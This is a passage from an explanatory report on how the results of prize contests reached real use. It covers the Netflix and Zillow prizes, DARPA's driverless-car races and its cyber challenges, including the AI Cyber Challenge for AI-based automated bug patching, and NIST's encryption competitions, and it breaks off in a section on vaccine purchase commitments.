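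The publicity was probably worth a lot, whether or not Netflix used the winning entry. The two algorithms it adopted may alone have been worth more than the million-dollar prize, since Amatriain says a better algorithm can be worth millions of dollars to an existing service. Netflix formally got the entry that contained them for a $50,000 Progress Prize, but the larger prize may still have been necessary, because fewer good teams might have entered without it.

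Pandora, an internet radio service, also built some ideas from the contest into its own system, according to its chief technical officer. Matrix factorisation spread widely, and *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) cites the contest as proof that it outperforms the older approach of comparing each film with its nearest neighbours. One of the most useful contributions was a blog post by Simon Funk, who did not win a prize. It described a practical way to run matrix factorisation on very large datasets by correcting the scores a little after each rating. The contest's open forum and its rule that winners publish their work did much to spread such methods.

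The prize also drew new researchers into the field, but they did not necessarily go to Netflix. Koren had moved to Yahoo by the time his team won, and members of another team founded a company that sells recommendation software. A sponsor may reasonably pay for these benefits. But they do little to justify the last two years of the contest if the purpose was to improve Netflix's own system, since Netflix already had most of what it used after the first year.

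### Zillow's use of its prize

The American property website Zillow ran a similar contest from 2017 to 2019, which attracted more than 3,800 teams. It offered $1 million for improvements to the Zestimate, its automatic estimate of a home's value. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Winners announced for the Zillow Prize*, the three winners beat the existing Zestimate by about 13 per cent. VentureBeat's *Zillow awards 1 million to team that reduced home valuation algorithm error* reports that Zillow planned to use parts of the winning algorithm and ideas from other leading teams, and expected its estimates to come about $1,300 closer to the sale price.

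Later that year, Zillow's *Introducing a new and improved Zestimate algorithm* announced that the company was already adding the winning team's ideas, including ways to account for features such as the number of bathroom fixtures, commuting times and the distance to a park or motorway. In 2021 Zillow moved the Zestimate to a neural network. RealTrends (2021) credits the winning team with the idea of applying such a model to property data for the whole country, and says the change would reduce processing time. Online Marketplaces' *Zillow Boosts its Zestimates Home Value Tool with Neural Network Capabilities* (2021) reports that Zillow had by then hired one of the winners, Jordan Meyer, as a senior scientist. According to National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Launches Zestimate With Neural Enhancements* (2021), the new version cut the typical error for homes not on the market by nearly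 a percentage point, to 6.9 per cent.

This counts as adoption, although Zillow, like Netflix, used selected ideas rather than the whole winning entry. Unlike Netflix, it took them from the overall winner, probably for several reasons. Zillow still needed to estimate sale prices when the contest ended, whereas Netflix cared less about predicting star ratings. The neural network was expected to make Zillow's system faster as well as more accurate. Meyer could also help with the work from inside the company.

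The evidence for Zillow's case is weaker than for Netflix's. Nearly all of it comes from the company's own announcements, which do not separate the effect of the winners' ideas from that of new data and other changes made at the same time. Adoption also does not prove that the estimates were good enough for every purpose. Zillow had begun to use the Zestimate as an opening cash offer when buying homes, but it closed its home-buying business in November 2021, saying that house prices had proved too hard to forecast.

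## How did the results of DARPA's challenges reach practice?

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds long-range research for the US armed forces, but it operates no truck convoys and has little software of its own to protect. Other organizations have to adopt what its contests produce, and usually none has agreed to do so when a contest begins. DARPA's best-known challenges are three races between driverless vehicles, a 2016 hacking tournament between machines, and the AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. The races, the tournament, and the AI Cyber Challenge all led to something that people now use, though not always the users DARPA or Congress intended.

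### Three races for driverless vehicles

In October 2000 Congress set a goal that a third of the armed forces' operational ground combat vehicles be unmanned by 2015. Progress under ordinary research contracts was slow, so DARPA used a new power to award prizes and announced a race across the Mojave Desert.

Each vehicle had to drive itself, with nobody on board and no remote control. Teams received the route as a list of GPS positions about two hours before the start, and each vehicle had ten hours to finish. The positions showed roughly where to go, but the vehicle had to detect rocks, ditches and fence posts.

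| Race | Course | Vehicles in the final | Finishers | First prize | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2004 | 142 miles of desert | 15 | 0 | $1 million, not won | Carnegie Mellon's Sandstorm, just over 7 miles |
| October 2005 | 132 miles of desert | 23 | 5 | $2 million | Stanford's Stanley, 6 hours 54 minutes |
| November 2007 | About 60 miles of streets on a closed air base | 11 | 6 | $2 million | Boss, from Carnegie Mellon and General Motors, just over 4 hours |

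All but one of the finalists in the second race, in 2005, went further than the best vehicle in the first race, in 2004. Stanley's lasers could scan the ground only about 20 metres ahead, which is too short a distance for fast driving. Its software therefore identified how the safe ground near the vehicle looked in the camera image, then searched the image for similar ground further away.

Unlike the earlier races, the 2007 Urban Challenge required vehicles to obey California's traffic laws, park, merge and take turns at junctions, among other robots and dozens of cars with human drivers. They had six hours to finish. This time DARPA also paid runners-up, with $1 million for second place and $500,000 for third. It spent $5.5 million on prizes across the three races, plus development money for some of the 2007 teams.

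### From the races to Waymo

DARPA's races contributed mainly people to Google's driverless-car project, and the winning cars, Stanley and Boss, never went into service. Sebastian Thrun, who had led Stanford's team, started the project in 2009. Chris Urmson, the technical leader of Carnegie Mellon's team, joined that year and later ran it. Other early members were Anthony Levandowski, who had entered a self-balancing motorcycle in the desert races, and Dmitri Dolgov, who had worked on Stanford's 2007 car and later became co-chief executive of Waymo.

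Google turned its self-driving car project into a separate company, Waymo, in 2016. In 2020, Waymo opened a driverless ride service to the public in Phoenix. Its cars now give more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026).

Whether Waymo's cars count as adoption depends on what is taken to be the output of the races. It is hard to call the cars direct descendants of the winning vehicles, because Google's engineers wrote new software and spent years and billions of dollars on problems that the races had not posed, such as cyclists, rain and passengers. The $2 million that DARPA paid for Stanley was very small compared with the cost of making the technology usable. But the engineers brought methods with them as well as general skill, and it is hard to imagine the project starting in the same form without them.

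Google might have tried driverless cars even without DARPA, since it was rich and interested in maps, and Thrun was already there in 2007, working on its street-level photographs. The races probably brought this forward by giving students and young engineers experience of building an entire vehicle, which few university projects did, and by showing publicly which of them were good at it. Employers could learn more from watching a one-day race than from reading many job applications.

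One losing entrant developed a sensor that others could buy. David Hall, an engineer whose company Velodyne made loudspeakers, entered the first race and decided that the available sensors were not good enough. He then designed a spinning unit with 64 lasers that measured the distance to everything around a vehicle many times a second. Five of the six vehicles that finished in 2007 carried one, and so did Google's first cars. A sensor is easier to adopt than a whole vehicle because buyers can fit it to their own systems.

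### The goal that Congress had set

The armed forces fell far short of the goal of having a third of their combat vehicles able to operate without a crew by 2015, although they had thousands of small remote-controlled robots for bomb disposal.

The law set a goal for military robotic vehicles but placed no order for them, and DARPA had no power to place one. The Army's main plan for robotic vehicles belonged to a separate programme, Future Combat Systems, which had its own contractors and which the Pentagon cancelled in 2009. The races therefore had no military adoption path, meaning no named people, steps or money to take an entry from the award to regular use. Google could offer the winners a budget and a problem it wanted to solve.

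The civilian and military uses of self-driving vehicles also became more different. Waymo's cars work in cities whose streets the company has already mapped in detail, while a combat vehicle may have to cross unmapped ground as an enemy jams its signals and shoots at it. The skills of the 2007 winners were closer to what Waymo needed.

Oshkosh, a manufacturer of military trucks, seemed the entrant best placed to supply the armed forces. It entered its TerraMax truck in all three races and completed the second. The Marine Corps later tested driverless cargo trucks based on TerraMax but did not buy a fleet. In 2024 the Marines began to receive an uncrewed missile launcher that Oshkosh builds on a light truck. A marine can drive the launcher remotely, or it can follow a vehicle that has a driver. It is hard to say how much the races contributed to its development.

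### Mayhem and the Cyber Grand Challenge

DARPA's next contest led to a product that the armed forces did buy. In the Cyber Grand Challenge (2014–2016), teams built machines that could find security flaws in software, repair their own copies and attack their opponents' copies without human help. Seven machines played the final in Las Vegas in August 2016. The $2 million first prize went to Mayhem, from ForAllSecure, a small company founded by researchers at Carnegie Mellon. Mayhem stopped working properly partway through the final but was already far enough ahead to win.

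The contest's programs ran only on a small operating system that DARPA had made for it, so ForAllSecure had to rework Mayhem for ordinary software before anyone could use it. From 2017 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, tried Mayhem with military teams, and in 2020 ForAllSecure announced a defence contract worth up to $45 million. In November 2025 Bugcrowd, which runs bug-bounty programmes for other companies, bought ForAllSecure.

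Mayhem is a clearer case of adoption than Waymo, since the product kept the winner's name and core method, and many of the same people worked on it. The evidence is still weaker than it looks, because the $45 million was a ceiling and neither the Pentagon nor the company seems to have published how many military programmes use Mayhem routinely.

Shellphish, the university team that came third, published its machine's code instead. As with the Netflix Prize, one part was easier to reuse than the whole. Few people seem to have run the complete machine, which was difficult to set up, but its central program-analysis toolkit, angr, became a standard tool for security researchers.

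### The AI Cyber Challenge

The AI Cyber Challenge was closer to its intended users' work. DARPA ran it from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, the government's agency for advanced health research. Competitors had to build systems that use large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, to find and repair security flaws in open-source software without human help. Hospitals, banks and power companies depend on this software, which anyone may use and change, but its maintainers are often volunteers.

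Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of the contest in *SoK*. Some of them competed in it and others helped run it, which gave them access to the records but also an interest in the result. They report that 42 teams took part in the 2024 semi-final and that the best seven went on to a final in which their systems ran unattended for about 143 hours.

The organisers planted 63 flaws in private copies of real projects, including the web-transfer tool curl and the network analyser Wireshark. They wrote most of the flaws by hand, basing them on old ones, so that the answers could not be in any language model's training data. As might happen in a working project, some tasks required a system to examine a complete new release, others to examine only a recent change, and others to judge whether another tool's warning was correct.

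The rules put a value on each type of result:

| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| An input that proves the flaw exists | 1 to 2 |
| A patch that removes the flaw and keeps the software working | 3 to 6 |
| A correct judgement on another tool's warning | 0.5 to 1 |
| A report that links findings about the same flaw | −7 to 7 |

For the first three, a system earned full points if it submitted immediately and half if it submitted at the last minute. DARPA (2025) announced with the scoring guide that patching a vulnerability would count three times as much as finding one. Zhang and colleagues explain that a patch helps developers more because it fixes the problem directly. A patch had to withstand the proofs from all the teams, not just from the team that wrote it.

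Inaccurate submissions also reduced a team's score on the challenge concerned. The reductions that Zhang and colleagues report fit the formula

score = points × [1 − (1 − *r*)⁴],

where *r* is the share of submissions that were accurate. At 90 per cent accuracy the loss is negligible. At 50 per cent it is about 6 per cent, and at 40 per cent about 13. The organisers wanted to discourage spam without frightening teams away from new techniques. A maintainer would be much less forgiving. Someone who gives up an evening to check ten reports and finds that five are wrong may not open the next ten.

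### Who won, and why

Team Atlanta, from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, won the $4 million first prize. The security company Trail of Bits won $3 million, and Theori, a US and South Korean firm, won $1.5 million. In the table, the scores and shares of correct patches come from Zhang and colleagues, and the spending figures come from Trail of Bits (2025).

| Team | Score | Spent on computing and AI models | Correct patches |
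|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | $103,300 | 84% |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | $39,600 | 79% |
| Theori | 210.7 | $31,800 | 32% |
| Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | $75,400 | 23% |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | $57,800 | 100% |

Although the formula penalized wrong submissions only mildly, Theori lost 16.3 points to them, enough to keep it out of second place. Reliability mattered even more. The systems from Trail of Bits and Theori stopped working about halfway through, and Team Atlanta built most of its lead after that. Another finalist found many flaws but lost most of its patch points because of a fault in its submission software.

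Zhang and colleagues then tried standard tools on the same flaws under laboratory conditions. Conventional fuzzing, which runs a program on many varied inputs, found 34 of the 63. Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding tool, patched 33 when given proof of the flaw. The researchers estimate that a system that only applied such basic techniques reliably would have finished in the top three. This is encouraging for adoption because users need reliability, although the contest required it for only six days.

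According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the teams together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 per cent) and patched 43 (68 per cent). Early news reports give lower percentages because DARPA first counted 70 planted flaws. The teams' systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted and produced patches for 11. Zhang and colleagues later raised the count to 25 real flaws in ten projects, with 12 patched.

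The cost is less certain. DARPA put it at about $152 per task and noted that bug bounties can range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. But the spending that Trail of Bits lists for the seven teams totals about $355,000, or roughly $1,000 per team for each of the 48 scored challenges. DARPA's announcement does not define a task, so both figures may be right, but a maintainer who budgeted $152 to scan a project could end up spending much more.

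### The money for integration

The contest paid out $29.5 million. Seven small companies received $1 million each to take part, and each of the seven finalists received $2 million to improve its system for the final. Only the remaining $8.5 million depended on the result. The $2 million awards kept whole teams together for a year, which few entrants could have afforded with only the chance of a prize.

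At the AI Cyber Challenge final, DARPA and ARPA-H added $1.4 million in prizes, up to $200,000 per team, for integrating entries into adopters' working systems. CyberScoop's *DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge reveals winning models for automated vulnerability discovery* reports that teams had to show that critical infrastructure was using their technology. ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care* mentions hospital systems as one possible place to use it, and says the agency had committed $20 million to prizes and to helping bring the technology into use.

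This $1.4 million could reduce the cost of integration, which a bigger first prize could not do. But it was less than 5 per cent of the total purse, and DARPA announced it after the teams had designed their systems. If the announcement had come two years earlier, some teams might have built something easier to install. The money also went to the teams, although maintainers would have to do much of the continuing work, especially checking reports and patches. No public account seems to show how much of the money the teams earned, or whether any hospital uses one of the systems.

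### What happened to the released code

Every finalist had agreed to publish its system as open-source software, which anyone could copy without asking permission. Four published theirs on the day of the awards, and the rest followed.

Getting it to run was another matter. Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *OSS-CRS*, examined all seven systems more than half a year later and called them "largely unusable outside their original teams". They found three obstacles:

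- Each team had built its own version of the same supporting software, such as tools to track spending on language models, and each version would need separate upkeep.
- The systems expected the contest's cloud computing environment, which the organisers had shut down. Team Atlanta's needed more than 20 virtual machines.
- Nobody could take the best part of one system and combine it with the best part of another without rewriting code.

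Chin and colleagues' phrase "largely unusable" is a little harsh. Trail of Bits had published a version of its system that it says runs on a laptop, and Chin and colleagues note that three teams had produced standalone versions and a fourth had written a guide to running its system locally. They also had a reason to stress the problem, because they were introducing their own remedy. But they were well placed to judge the winning system, since several of them came from the same Georgia Tech group as Team Atlanta, which built it.

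Their remedy, OSS-CRS, is a shared platform that supplies the common parts and runs on one machine. They moved three of Team Atlanta's flaw-finding programs onto it in roughly three, four and one days of work, dropping some components but barely changing the main methods. They ran the programs on eight open-source projects, allowing 24 hours and $50 of language-model use for each, and found ten previously unknown flaws. When they wrote the paper, maintainers had fixed three and confirmed one, and had not yet responded to the other six.

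Eight days of work is very little compared with a $4 million prize. That figure excludes building the platform, and the people who did the work already knew the winning system, so an outsider would need longer. Still, it suggests that the system had been hard to use mainly because of where it ran, and that DARPA could have avoided much of that difficulty by asking for a version that runs on an ordinary machine. At $50 a scan, weekly scans would cost a project $2,600 a year, plus the computer.

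The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body within the Linux Foundation, has taken on some of the follow-up through a special interest group for these systems, part of its AI security working group. OpenSSF's *AIxCC Part 4* (2026) describes teams finding flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and in the printing software CUPS, and learning how to present AI findings to maintainers.

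That last subject matters because maintainers had begun to resent such findings. Chin and colleagues recount that curl closed its bug-bounty programme after a flood of unconfirmed AI-written reports, and that the maintainers of the video software FFmpeg complained when Google sent them valid reports without patches. The finalists' systems should be more welcome because they prove each flaw and propose a repair, but maintainers still need to read the patches before accepting them. In the laboratory comparison by Zhang and colleagues, between 38 and 46 per cent of the patches from two basic AI tools passed every automatic check but were wrong when people read them. For the better finalists, about a fifth or less of the patches were wrong.

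In nearly all these cases, the systems' developers or other researchers ran them and reported flaws to the maintainers. The open-source projects have gained real fixes from the contest, but there seems to be no public record of maintainers adopting a finalist's system as part of their normal work.

### Team Atlanta at Microsoft

Routine use came through a large company, Microsoft. Taesoo Kim, who led Team Atlanta, joined it after the contest with several other team members. In Microsoft's *From research to reality*, Kim explains that they considered several employers and chose Microsoft partly because it has an enormous amount of code.

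At Microsoft they helped build a scanner code-named MDASH. It uses more than 100 specialised AI agents to search a codebase for possible flaws. Other agents then debate whether each finding is genuine, and a final stage tries to prove the flaw exists by making the program fail. Kim says all the group's work at Microsoft drew on ideas and lessons from the contest.

In May, Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) reported that MDASH had helped researchers find 16 flaws in Windows, which the company repaired. By July, Microsoft was deploying MDASH across Windows, according to Endicott's *Microsoft is using AI to find Windows vulnerabilities before attackers do* (2026), and Kim describes scans as a frequent step before Microsoft releases software. In September, DiMolfetta's *Microsoft brings AI vulnerability-hunting tool to government cloud* (2026) reported that selected US agencies could try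 the tool. Some of the contest's ideas may therefore return to the government that paid for them as a commercial product.

Open-source projects have benefited as well. Zhang (2026), in *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports*, writes that MDASH led to 59 reports to the Linux kernel's maintainers, who had merged 38 fixes by November. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a trial in which Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub filtered thousands of raw AI findings down to 99 checked reports for six projects. That filtering costs money, which a company of Microsoft's size can afford.

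Most of this evidence comes from Microsoft, which sells MDASH. The merged kernel fixes are the best outside confirmation, because the kernel's maintainers had no obligation to accept them. It is also unclear how much the contest added, because Microsoft had its own security researchers and access to the latest models, and other companies that had won nothing released similar tools within months.

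### Have general-purpose models overtaken the finalists?

The finalists built their systems around the language models of 2025, and language models have improved a great deal since. Neowin's *Microsoft unveils MDASH, a multi-model agentic AI system that beats Anthropic's Mythos* lists OpenAI's Daybreak and Anthropic's Claude Security and Project Glasswing as services that examine code and suggest repairs. In June OpenAI began offering help to open-source projects through a scheme named Patch the Planet (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI's new Daybreak initiative will help open-source projects fend off bugs*). In November it released GPT-6 Cyber, a model made for finding and patching flaws (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*).

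In August 2025, a maintainer would have compared a finalist's system with conventional tools. By late 2026, the alternative is one of these services, supported by a large AI company and possibly free. Adopting a 2025 contest entry therefore brings less benefit than it did, while installing and maintaining it takes about as much work as before.

The contest's methods may still be useful. In May, MDASH scored 88.45 per cent on CyberGym, a public test in which a system must reproduce known flaws from a description and the source code. It used models available to anyone and finished about five points ahead of the next entry. Microsoft concluded that the software around the model contributes a great deal. Georgia Tech's *Professor Kim Leads New Cybersecurity Initiative at Microsoft* reports that MDASH later scored 96 per cent, ahead of the strongest general models from Anthropic and OpenAI in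 Microsoft's comparison, at nearly half the computing cost.

CyberGym is an imperfect guide because it gives models a description of the flaw, which a maintainer looking for unknown flaws doesn't have. No one seems to have tested the released 2025 systems against the newest models on equal terms. Most likely, general-purpose models have overtaken the finalists' systems as released, but a well-built system around a model still adds something. OSS-CRS may have an advantage because its users can switch to a newer model by changing a setting.

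### People, a company or released code

The table sets out the routes by which results of these contests reached users, and who paid for the work after the prize.

| Route | Example | Who paid to make it usable | Use by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Stanford and Carnegie Mellon engineers at Google | Google, then Waymo's investors | Over half a million rides a week |
| People | Team Atlanta members at Microsoft | Microsoft | Scans of Windows and other Microsoft code |
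| A company | ForAllSecure's Mayhem | The company, its investors and defence customers | On sale, amount of use not public |
| Released code | Seven AI Cyber Challenge systems | Their authors, with some integration money | Flaws found and fixed, no sign of routine use by maintainers |

The results of DARPA's challenges have been used most when the competitors themselves carried them into new jobs, but this route gives the sponsor the least control, because winners go where they find funding and interesting problems. The vehicle races had a military purpose but led to a taxi service. Team Atlanta's move to Microsoft was closer to DARPA's interests, since both organizations wanted safer software. The team's members also moved as a group, so they brought habits of working together that published code can't capture.

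A company keeps the system and its developers together, and a government can contract with it for support and updates. Theori has taken this route since the AI Cyber Challenge. Its subsidiary Xint later worked for DARPA in a bounty programme for open-source software, and in September 2026 DARPA selected it to study the security of messaging apps that the military uses, according to Business Wire's *DARPA Selects Xint.io to Research Source Code Vulnerabilities in Critical Messaging Applications* (2026). The source is a company press release and the work is research, so it shows a sponsor returning to a contestant but does not yet show regular use. A company taking this route also has to survive until customers arrive, and ForAllSecure waited four years for its large defence contract.

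Releasing an entry's code gives the most people the right to use it and costs the sponsor almost nothing. The code also stays available if a winner goes to work for one company, as Team Atlanta's has since its leader joined Microsoft. But adopters still need someone to install the code, and volunteers who maintain software in their spare time are among the least able to do that themselves.

The speed of adoption also differed. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public 15 years after the 2005 race, while Microsoft was using MDASH across Windows within a year of the AI Cyber Challenge. Much of this difference is due to the product, since engineers can check a scanner's results for mistakes, but a driverless car has to be safe before it carries passengers.

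These cases are too few, and too famous, to show that one route is generally best. Waymo is well known because it succeeded, while nobody has traced the later jobs of most of the engineers who raced in the desert. Google, Microsoft and ForAllSecure each had a strong reason of their own to finish the work, and the money to pay the people who had begun it. The volunteers who received the released code also had a strong reason but lacked the money, and so far the people who wrote the code have been its most productive users.

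## Does a commitment made in advance lead to adoption?

Before a contest opens, a sponsor or adopter can promise to write the winner into a technical standard, buy it, or pay people for using it. Such a promise, called an advance commitment, may encourage entrants to build something fit for regular use, and it makes backing out harder for whoever made it. Google and Microsoft made no promise before DARPA's contests to use the results.

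### Why entrants fear that the buyer will back out

Suppose a new infection test would be worth $5 million to a group of hospitals, and a company would have to spend $2 million to develop it and $1 million to produce it. A price of $4 million would leave both sides $1 million better off. But once the company has spent the $2 million on development, the hospitals can offer just $1.2 million. If nobody else wants the test, the company does better to accept, because the offer covers production and refusing would not recover the development money. It still loses $1.8 million overall, so a company that expects this will not develop the test.

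Economists call this the hold-up problem. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) describes how it affects vaccines for poor countries. Manufacturers pay for research and factories before they negotiate a price, so they may decide not to develop a vaccine, or may build too small a factory.

US agencies must have the money for a cash prize before they announce a contest, so entrants need not worry that the prize is unfunded. But a cash prize gives them no reason to spend money on production, support or documentation, which matter only if someone will use the entry after the award.

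A commitment also affects the adopter's choice. The adopter uses an entry if the benefit *B* exceeds the integration cost *I* plus the maintenance cost *M*. If breaking a promise would cost the adopter an amount *F*, the condition becomes

*B* + *F* > *I* + *M*.

Unlike the purse, *F* affects the decision. In the earlier example, the winner would cost $0.2 million more than it saved. A sponsor that had to pay $0.3 million to withdraw would adopt it anyway, even though it was not worth having.

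### A cash prize or a follow-on contract?

Che, Iossa and Rey (2021) show in *Prizes versus Contracts as Incentives for Innovation* that a sponsor can often do better by making the production contract part of the inventor's reward than by paying a cash prize and then hiring whichever firm can produce the invention most cheaply.

In their model, the more effort an innovator makes, the more likely a valuable innovation becomes, but the buyer cannot observe that effort. The buyer then sees how valuable the innovation is and chooses a firm, possibly the innovator, to carry it out. If the buyer knew every firm's costs, the simple approach would be best. Usually the buyer doesn't know them, so it can't bargain the price down to the true cost, and the chosen firm makes some profit.

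The buyer has to leave this profit to somebody. If it favours the innovator when choosing a supplier, the profit can reward good work, but a more expensive firm will sometimes get the contract. A slight preference costs the buyer very little because it changes the choice only when two firms are almost equally attractive, whereas every dollar of prize money costs a full dollar.

The main condition depends on what Che and colleagues call the incentive benefit:

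β(*v*) = λ × *fₑ*(*v* | *e*) / *f*(*v* | *e*).

Here *v* is the value of the innovation, *e* is the innovator's effort, and *f*(*v* | *e*) is the probability density of *v* given *e*. *fₑ* is the rate at which this density changes as effort increases, so the fraction is positive for values that more effort makes more likely and negative for those it makes less likely. The multiplier λ measures how much the buyer would gain from a stronger incentive. β(*v*) is therefore the benefit to the buyer of promising the innovator one more dollar if the innovation turns out to be worth *v*.

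When β(*v*) is negative, the buyer should disadvantage the innovator in the competition for the contract. When it is between 0 and 1, the buyer should favour the innovator but pay no prize. A cash prize is worthwhile only when β(*v*) > 1, and only if the buyer also strongly favours the innovator in awarding the contract.

Che and colleagues give an example with two firms, each with a cost equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The table shows how strongly the buyer should favour the innovator, assuming at least one firm's cost is low enough for the project to go ahead.

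| Value of the innovation | β(*v*) | The innovator gets the contract if its cost is below | Cash prize? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | −0.72 | 74% of its rival's | No |
| 0.70 | 0.48 | 132% of its rival's | No |
| 0.95 | Above 1 | 200% of its rival's | Yes |

The value of an innovation may be hard to specify in an enforceable contract. Che and colleagues therefore consider a buyer that can commit only to how it will choose a supplier, and that may cancel once it sees the result. Such a buyer should always favour the innovator. Because the buyer will go ahead only if the innovation is worth the price, the innovator still has a reason to do good work. A commitment can therefore be useful even if the buyer doesn't promise to use whatever wins.

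South Korea has a rule of this kind for companies that propose infrastructure projects. When firms bid to build the project, the proposer gets a 5 per cent bonus, or 10 per cent if the authority leaves the proposal unchanged. Favouring the innovator makes less sense when it is a small research team that would struggle to manufacture anything, a case the model also covers.

The evidence that such contracts lead to adoption is thin. Che and colleagues cite a study of a US defence programme for small businesses, which found that more valuable innovations were more likely to lead to contracts. This fits the theory, but it would also happen if the Defense Department simply bought what it needed most.

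### NIST's promise to standardise the winner

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes the encryption standards that US federal agencies must follow. Companies that sell to the agencies must also follow them, and many others choose to. In NIST's best-known competitions, the reward was that the winning design would become the standard, and there was no prize money.

In January 1997 NIST announced that it would replace the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a 1970s method of scrambling data. DES used a 56-bit key, short enough for a computer to try every possibility, and in 1998 a purpose-built machine found a key in less than three days. NIST asked for a replacement with keys of at least 128 bits that anyone worldwide could use without paying royalties.

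NIST accepted 15 candidates and invited everyone, including rival designers, to attack them. Cryptographers broke one entry, Magenta, at the conference where its designers presented it. Route Fifty's *NIST goes public to keep federal secrets* (2001) reports that NIST received more than 1,400 pages of comments and analysis. In October 2000 NIST chose Rijndael, designed by two Belgian cryptographers, and in November 2001 it published the design as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES).

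AES now protects most web traffic, Wi-Fi networks and encrypted disks. NIST says its testing programme had validated more than 5,700 implementations of AES by 2020, though that figure doesn't measure how much people use them.

The commitment helped. Federal agencies gave AES a guaranteed group of users, and manufacturers could support it without worrying that the government would choose something else. The open contest also won over an industry that had distrusted the government's handling of DES. RSA Security, whose own entry had lost, gave the NIST team an award.

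But adopters also had other good reasons to choose AES. It was free, and it was faster and safer than the stopgap replacement, which ran DES three times. Engineers were writing new standards for Wi-Fi and web encryption at about that time, so they could include AES from the start. Intel and other chipmakers later built AES instructions into their processors, which made it faster still.

### Why SHA-3 displaced so little

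NIST's next competition was for a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. Software uses these fingerprints to check that nobody has altered a file, so it should be practically impossible to find two files with the same fingerprint. In 2004 and 2005, researchers published serious attacks on two widely used hash functions, MD5 and SHA-1. NIST already had a newer family, SHA-2, but its design resembled SHA-1's, and many cryptographers feared it would be broken next.

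NIST called for entries in 2007, accepted 51, chose Keccak in 2012, and published it as the SHA-3 standard in 2015. By then the expected attack on SHA-2 had not come. Organisations that needed to abandon SHA-1 moved to SHA-2, which their software already supported and which usually ran faster on ordinary processors. NIST continued to approve SHA-2 and presented SHA-3 as an alternative.

| Competition | Call for entries | Accepted entries | First standard | Condition of the existing system at the time of the standard |
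|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES | 1997 | 15 | 2001 | DES keys were short enough to search |
| SHA-3 | 2007 | 51 | 2015 | SHA-2 was still sound |
| Post-quantum | 2016 | 69 | 2024 | Existing methods seemed safe until someone built a large quantum computer |

AES and SHA-3 came from similar contests run by the same sponsor, which promised to standardise each winner, but AES was adopted far more widely. The most likely reason is that adopters urgently needed to replace DES but had little to gain from replacing SHA-2. A commitment to standardise can't make up for a small benefit. The promise may still have helped AES, because without it companies might have replaced DES with several incompatible ciphers.

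SHA-3 was still worth having, because a tested replacement would have been ready if someone had broken SHA-2 in 2016. Among other uses, it is a component of the post-quantum standards, and the cryptocurrency Ethereum uses an early version of Keccak.

After Keccak won, NIST nearly damaged confidence in it by proposing in 2013 to lower some of its security settings to make it faster. NIST dropped the idea after cryptographers protested, partly because newly leaked documents had suggested that US intelligence had tampered with an earlier standard. Adopters who trust a design because they watched others attack it may not trust a version that the sponsor later changed.

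### Post-quantum standards and the slow switch

A large enough quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the methods computers mostly use to agree on secret keys and to sign messages, which proves who sent them. Nobody is known to have built one, but a spy could record encrypted messages now and read them once such a computer exists. NIST asked for replacements in 2016, chose the first four in 2022, and published three standards in August 2024, one for agreeing on keys and two for signatures.

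Public attacks eliminated some promising candidates. In early 2022 a researcher broke Rainbow, a finalist, in a weekend on a laptop. Later that year two others broke SIKE, which NIST had kept for further study, in about an hour on a single processor core. Both candidates had survived years of examination. NIST had promised only to standardise designs that withstood the contest. If it had promised in 2020 to standardise either of these by name, it would have had to break its promise or publish an unsafe standard.

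NIST has continued to evaluate further signature schemes, and researchers now use AI models to look for attacks on them. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced an attack that significantly weakened one of the schemes, HAWK. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES* reports that the model took about 60 hours to find it. The model also sped up an attack on a version of AES with seven rounds of scrambling instead of the usual ten. Neither finding affected systems in use.

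*Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that adopters can check a result like the one on HAWK for themselves, because anyone can run the code, which takes a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, and see whether it recovers keys and signs messages. A claim that an attack has only become somewhat faster is much harder to check. In a passage posted by Willison (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green argues that there could hardly be a better time for AI to have become good at such attacks, because the world is just now choosing its new algorithms.

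Publishing the standards did not complete the switch. Browser makers and large websites moved quickly to the new way of agreeing on keys, since a few companies control much of the software at both ends. Signatures are harder to switch because the new ones are larger (at least 2,420 bytes in the main new standard, compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve signature) and because organisations have to find and update every device and certificate that relies on the old methods. In 2022 the US government set a goal of removing most of the risk by 2035.

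Green described the transition as still under way in the passage that Willison posted in July 2026, nearly two years after NIST published the standards.

An organisation has more reason to switch when its old methods start to look unsafe, but it can switch quickly only if a tested replacement already exists. NIST published its first post-quantum standards eight years after its call for entries, which is too long to wait once a threat is close. A commitment to standardise may therefore be valuable mainly because it means the replacement is ready when adopters decide they need it.

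### A promise to buy vaccines

An advance market commitment (AMC) is a promise to pay a set price for a product that meets a published standard, if customers want it. Every product that meets the standard is eligible, so there is no single winner. In 2007 five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to an AMC for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. Gavi, an international organisation that buys vaccines for poorer countries, launched the scheme in 2009.

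Gavi's *How it works* sets out the terms:

- **Eligibility.** An independent committee decided whether a vaccine met a published list of minimum requirements.
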